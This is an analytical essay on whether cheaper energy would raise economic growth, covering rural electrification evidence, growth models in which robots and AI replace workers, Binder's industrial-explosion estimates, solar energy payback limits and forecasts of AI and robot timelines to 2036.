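Connecting households seems to do less for growth. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered randomly chosen groups of rural Kenyan households cheap or free grid connections. Their *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020) reports no meaningful effect on incomes, health or education in the medium term. A family that can't afford a fridge or a sewing machine gets little from a connection beyond lighting and phone charging, however cheap the electricity is.

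Forecasts for whole countries disagree. Oxford Smith School's *10% GDP boost to Global South from clean energy transition* describes a report forecasting that a rapid switch to renewables would double productivity in the energy sector and raise GDP by around 10% by mid-century in many low- and middle-income countries. Over 25 years, a 10% gain adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. The report, which the energy company SSE funded, lists Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mozambique among the countries likely to benefit. If energy's share of GDP stays constant, halving its cost raises output by 10% only when that share is about 14%. That is far above the American share, so the forecast seems high for most countries unless it also counts the benefits of more reliable power.

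Conte, Cruz and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Green Development*, they use a model of the world economy to test whether renewables could help poor regions grow faster, and their preliminary answer is no. In the model, some poor regions with excellent sun specialise in clean energy. But rich, productive regions also innovate in it, because they start with better technology and larger markets, and the least productive places still fall behind. They plan to test whether power lines between Africa and Europe, or policies that help poor regions adopt technology from the leading ones, would change the result.

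## Does cheap energy matter more if machines do most of the work?

The growth estimates so far assume that people do most of the work. An economy can't manufacture more workers, so cheap energy makes it somewhat larger before a labour shortage limits further growth. If robots and AI could replace workers, the economy could build everything it needs to grow, and a labour shortage would no longer limit the gains from cheap energy.

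### A faster economy instead of a slightly larger one

Suppose output depends on three inputs, with exponents that roughly match each input's share of costs:

output = A × labour^0.65 × machines^0.30 × energy^0.05

If the number of workers stays the same, doubling both machines and energy raises output by only 27%. Each further doubling adds another 27% but also doubles the number of machines that wear out and need replacing, so growth fades unless technology improves.

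If machines can do everything that workers did, they take over labour's exponent:

output = A × machines^0.95 × energy^0.05

Doubling machines and energy now doubles output. An economy that reinvests a steady share of its output can keep growing at the same rate without new ideas, and that rate depends on how much each machine produces.

In this economy, making energy ten times cheaper raises each machine's output, net of energy costs, by about 13%. This is close to the 12% gain in the previous section, but here it raises the growth rate. If machines produce 80% of their own value each year and 10% of them wear out, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year, doubling about every year. With cheaper energy the rate is 0.8, and after ten years the economy is 2.8 times as large as it would otherwise be.

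This result requires machines to replace workers almost everywhere. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, models a narrower kind of automation, in which robots and solar panels produce more robots and panels while people still make the final goods. He notes that economists who study robots and growth generally ignore the energy that robots use. In his model, robots and panels can sustain growth without technical progress if the panels yield enough energy. But output per person grows at only a fraction of the rate of energy per person:

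fraction = energy's exponent ÷ (energy's exponent + labour's exponent)

With the exponents above, that is 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or about 7%. Even if energy per person doubled every year, output per person would grow by only about 5% a year, though that would be extraordinary for a rich country.

### Energy as a share of what a robot costs

Energy's share of costs could rise a lot in an automated economy, though probably not at first. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000 and draws about one kilowatt. Its AI runs on data-centre servers that each draw 12 kilowatts and cost $425,000, including their share of the building. One server can do the computing for about 30 robots if each robot needs as much computing as a human brain. The number of robots per server is the weakest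 of his figures, because estimates of the brain's computing span a factor of 10,000.

Each robot and its share of a server then cost about $44,000 and draw 1.4 kilowatts. The table assumes that they run all year and last five years, that investors want a 10% annual return and that electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour.

| Price of robots and servers | Machines, $ a year | Electricity, $ a year | Electricity's share | Saving if electricity gets ten times cheaper |
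|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's figures | 11,700 | 740 | 6% | 5% |
| Ten times cheaper | 1,170 | 740 | 39% | 35% |
| 100 times cheaper | 117 | 740 | 86% | 78% |

In the first row, the robot costs about $1.40 an hour, and Binder values the human work it replaces at $30 an hour, so no plausible electricity price would stop a firm from buying one. Cheap energy starts to matter for the cost of robot labour only once the machines are much cheaper.

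### When would intelligence cost as much as electricity?

Altman expects machines to get cheaper in this way once robots build more robots, chip factories and data centres, so he thinks the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity".

Electricity is still a small part of the annual cost of the one-gigawatt data centre described earlier. The chips cost about $9.2 billion a year, the building and other equipment $1.8 billion, and electricity $0.5 billion. Everything else would have to become about 21 times cheaper for electricity to make up half the total, and about 190 times cheaper for it to make up 90%.

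Chips would have to get cheaper first. If robots built and equipped the building for free but the owner still paid today's price for chips, the total cost would fall by only 16%. Making chips cheap would require automating the chip factories, the very precise machines inside them and the firms that supply those machines. Part of a chip's price is also the designer's profit, which lasts until competitors can offer equally good chips.

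Altman's claim is about electricity's share of the cost of AI, so it could come true while electricity stays expensive. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for his average ChatGPT query costs about 0.002 cents. A tenfold fall in the price of electricity would cut the cost of AI by about 4% today, but by about 81% if electricity made up 90% of that cost.

### The industrial explosion

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, work through a similar loop in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages:

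1. *AI directs human workers.* People still do the physical work, but AI designs the products, plans the factories and tells workers what to do. Hadshar and Davidson argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. *Robots replace the workers.* With today's physical technology, they estimate that robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year.
3. *Nanotechnology takes over.* Tiny machines build things with atomic precision. By comparison with living cells and past cost declines, Hadshar and Davidson think such machines could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

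In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill expect growth to speed up because making more robots gives AI more experience to learn from and more resources for research. They argue that the case for this kind of self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

Energy is a serious problem for the first stage. With existing processes, making ten times as many goods takes nearly ten times as much energy. The solar market has been growing by about 27% a year (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026, *Photovoltaics Report*). At that rate, solar output would take almost ten years to grow tenfold, and it supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity now. Better management could save some energy, but the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the physical minimum. AI-directed workers could presumably build power plants faster, but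 tenfold growth within a few years seems too optimistic.

The estimate for the second stage has better support, because Binder got a similar answer from detailed industrial data.

### Binder's growth model

Binder starts with US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries bought from the others in 2017. Making steel, for example, takes ore, coal, electricity and machinery, and making machinery takes steel. He adds data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, then replaces the human workers in the model with robots and computing. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced.

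*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the economy would double in about a year with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The doubling time is 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, buildings take an average of six months to become useful, and mining needs twice as much equipment. If half of output went to consumers, the economy would double every 20 months.

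*The AI industrial explosion part 4* covers energy. It also excludes buildings and equipment that exist only to serve human workers, which makes growth faster in its analysis.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix of fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Everything electric, powered by solar | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Free energy | about 1.5 | 5.5 months |

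Free energy would therefore let an automated, solar-powered economy grow about three times as fast. For today's economy, the estimate in the previous section was a one-time gain of 11%. This difference is the best evidence that automation makes cheap energy matter more.

Solar farms take a lot of equipment for what they produce each year. In Binder's solar-powered economy, the power industry needs 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, while the steel industry needs under three weeks. He also warns that if energy were free, steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

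These are speeds for an economy that already consists mostly of robots and heavy industry. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models how long it takes to get there. The existing economy invests a share f of its output in the automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. If it grows at a rate g and needs c dollars of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, then

years until total output doubles = ln(1 + g × c ÷ f) ÷ g

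With illustrative values of 0.7 for g, 2 for c and 20% for f, the first doubling takes three years, or 3.9 if people invest only 10%. In Binder's more detailed version, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants are already a large industry and expensive to expand.

### The limit set by energy payback

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as people used to make it. If the payback time is T years and a solar-powered economy spends a share s of its electricity on building more solar, then

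doubling time = 0.69 × T ÷ s

The formula ignores panels that wear out, which matters only when growth is slow.

Philipps and Warmuth give an energy payback time of about one year for current solar systems, depending on the location. It is much shorter in sunny places. An earlier edition of their report gave 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021). Vernon cites an analysis in which modern panels return about 30 times the energy used to make them, even at a site that isn't very sunny. Over a 30-year life, that is also a payback time of about one year.

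Researchers don't agree on a method, though. Khan, Ali and Khan, in *Energy payback assessment framework for distributed PV systems*, found published payback times from 1.45 years to more than a decade. Many studies also count each unit of solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy a power station would have used to make it. Binder's figure of 1.6 years counts the electricity itself, which is more relevant to an economy without fuel.

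| Payback time | Doubling time if all output builds more solar | If 25% does | If 10% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 years | 0.3 years | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1.6 years | 1.1 | 4.4 | 11.1 |

With a one-year payback, a solar-powered economy could double in about eight months at the fastest, if it used all its electricity for growth. If it used a quarter, doubling would take almost three years.

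The world is already close to that second case. It added 511 gigawatts of solar in 2025, when the fleet averaged about 2,140 gigawatts. If a solar plant takes one year to generate the energy used to build it, building the new plants took energy equal to about 24% of the fleet's output that year. Much of that energy came from coal, so solar growth doesn't yet depend on solar output, but it would if solar were the main source of energy.

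Delays slow growth further, because manufacturers use energy to make panels before the panels produce any. An average delay of six months raises the doubling time from eight months to twelve, and a two-year delay raises it to about twenty.

Better panels could greatly raise the limit. Today's panels contain a lot of glass and metal so that they can survive outdoors for decades. An economy that doubled every few months could use flimsier ones, because each panel would need to last only long enough to help build its replacements. Binder sketches a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Machines would unroll it over the ground and staple it down, and it would last a year. The system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Including factories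 and delays, it could double in about 16 days.

Nobody has built such a system. It depends on thin perovskite cells that aren't yet in mass production and on batteries with a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. But even if the real energy payback time were ten times longer, it would still be much shorter than today's. Energy payback time therefore limits a boom built with current solar technology much more than it limits what is physically possible.

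### Reasons to expect slower growth

Binder's six-month average delay for buildings is realistic only in places that build quickly. Tesla, for example, built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that, with unlimited money, a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China but two years or more in most Western countries. Robot crews could work around the clock, but that wouldn't shorten the wait for a permit or a grid connection.

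*Some jobs may stay human.* Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This assumes that all those workers can learn the remaining task. He also measures physical output rather than GDP. If factories made 20 times as many goods but people still wanted human teachers and nurses, spending would shift towards those services, and GDP would grow much more slowly than physical output.

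*Governments may forbid it.* Binder expects competition to undo most restrictions, because a state or country that bans the robots would fall behind its neighbours in wealth and power. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the series, he defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Competition is a good reason to expect that some country will eventually allow a boom, but most countries could still delay one past 2036. They already delay ordinary solar farms, even though people find these far less frightening than an economy without workers.

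If materials ran short, even a large rise in mining costs would slow growth little, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is the exception, because building four times today's stock of machines and buildings would use up most of the remaining oil. An automated economy would therefore have to switch to electricity fairly early, which is why the slower solar row in the table above matters. Land is a more distant limit. Covering all the world's land with Binder's solar film would supply about 330 times as much power as the world uses now. That is a little over eight doublings, so power use that doubled every year would reach this limit within nine years.

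*Chips are hard to make.* Some readers of Binder's first post thought that chip production would hold everything else back. He answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build many more chip factories. That is a fair reply on cost, but it doesn't address the readers' objection, which was about time. The most advanced chip factories rely on a complex supply chain with long lead times, which extra money may not shorten much.

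Economists who expect slow growth mostly reject the assumption that machines will do most of the work. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, and objects that it essentially assumes AI won't improve beyond its 2023 abilities. It already has, by a wide margin, so the estimate is probably too low. But fully automating physical work is a much larger step, and industrial data can't show when it will happen.

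### Could this happen by 2036?

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they used to. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping.

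One of them is Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecast of tenfold cheaper energy assumed that no very powerful AI would arrive by 2040. If the new forecast is right, that assumption is wrong and the old forecast doesn't apply. The update's weakness is that it relies heavily on one recent estimate that the team's own model had not predicted. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain.

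Robots are further behind. They can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but Denain and Rivière find that most of the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 couldn't do much useful work. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also learn to control a robot, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades. That seems plausible, but the world currently makes only enough of the precision gears used in robot joints for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

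If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They assume people still run the factories, so output might be higher if very capable AI ran them. Ten million robots and their servers would use only about 0.4% of the world's electricity. The mines, smelters and factories where the robots worked would use much more.

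On Binder's schedule, if AGI arrived at the start of 2028, electricity generation would double by about 2032 and double again by about 2034. If AGI arrived in 2032, generation would have only just doubled by 2036. He expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

Electricity could stay expensive for longer than that, because solar farms would have to offer the same return as new factories to attract investment. In an economy growing at 48% a year, the rate in Binder's solar case, that return could be about 48%. The example plant would then need to sell power at about $196 per megawatt-hour instead of $32. To sell it at $15, the plant would have to cost only about $54 per kilowatt to build, instead of $700. Robots might eventually make plants that cheap, but during the boom people could have several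 times as much energy as today without it being nearly free.
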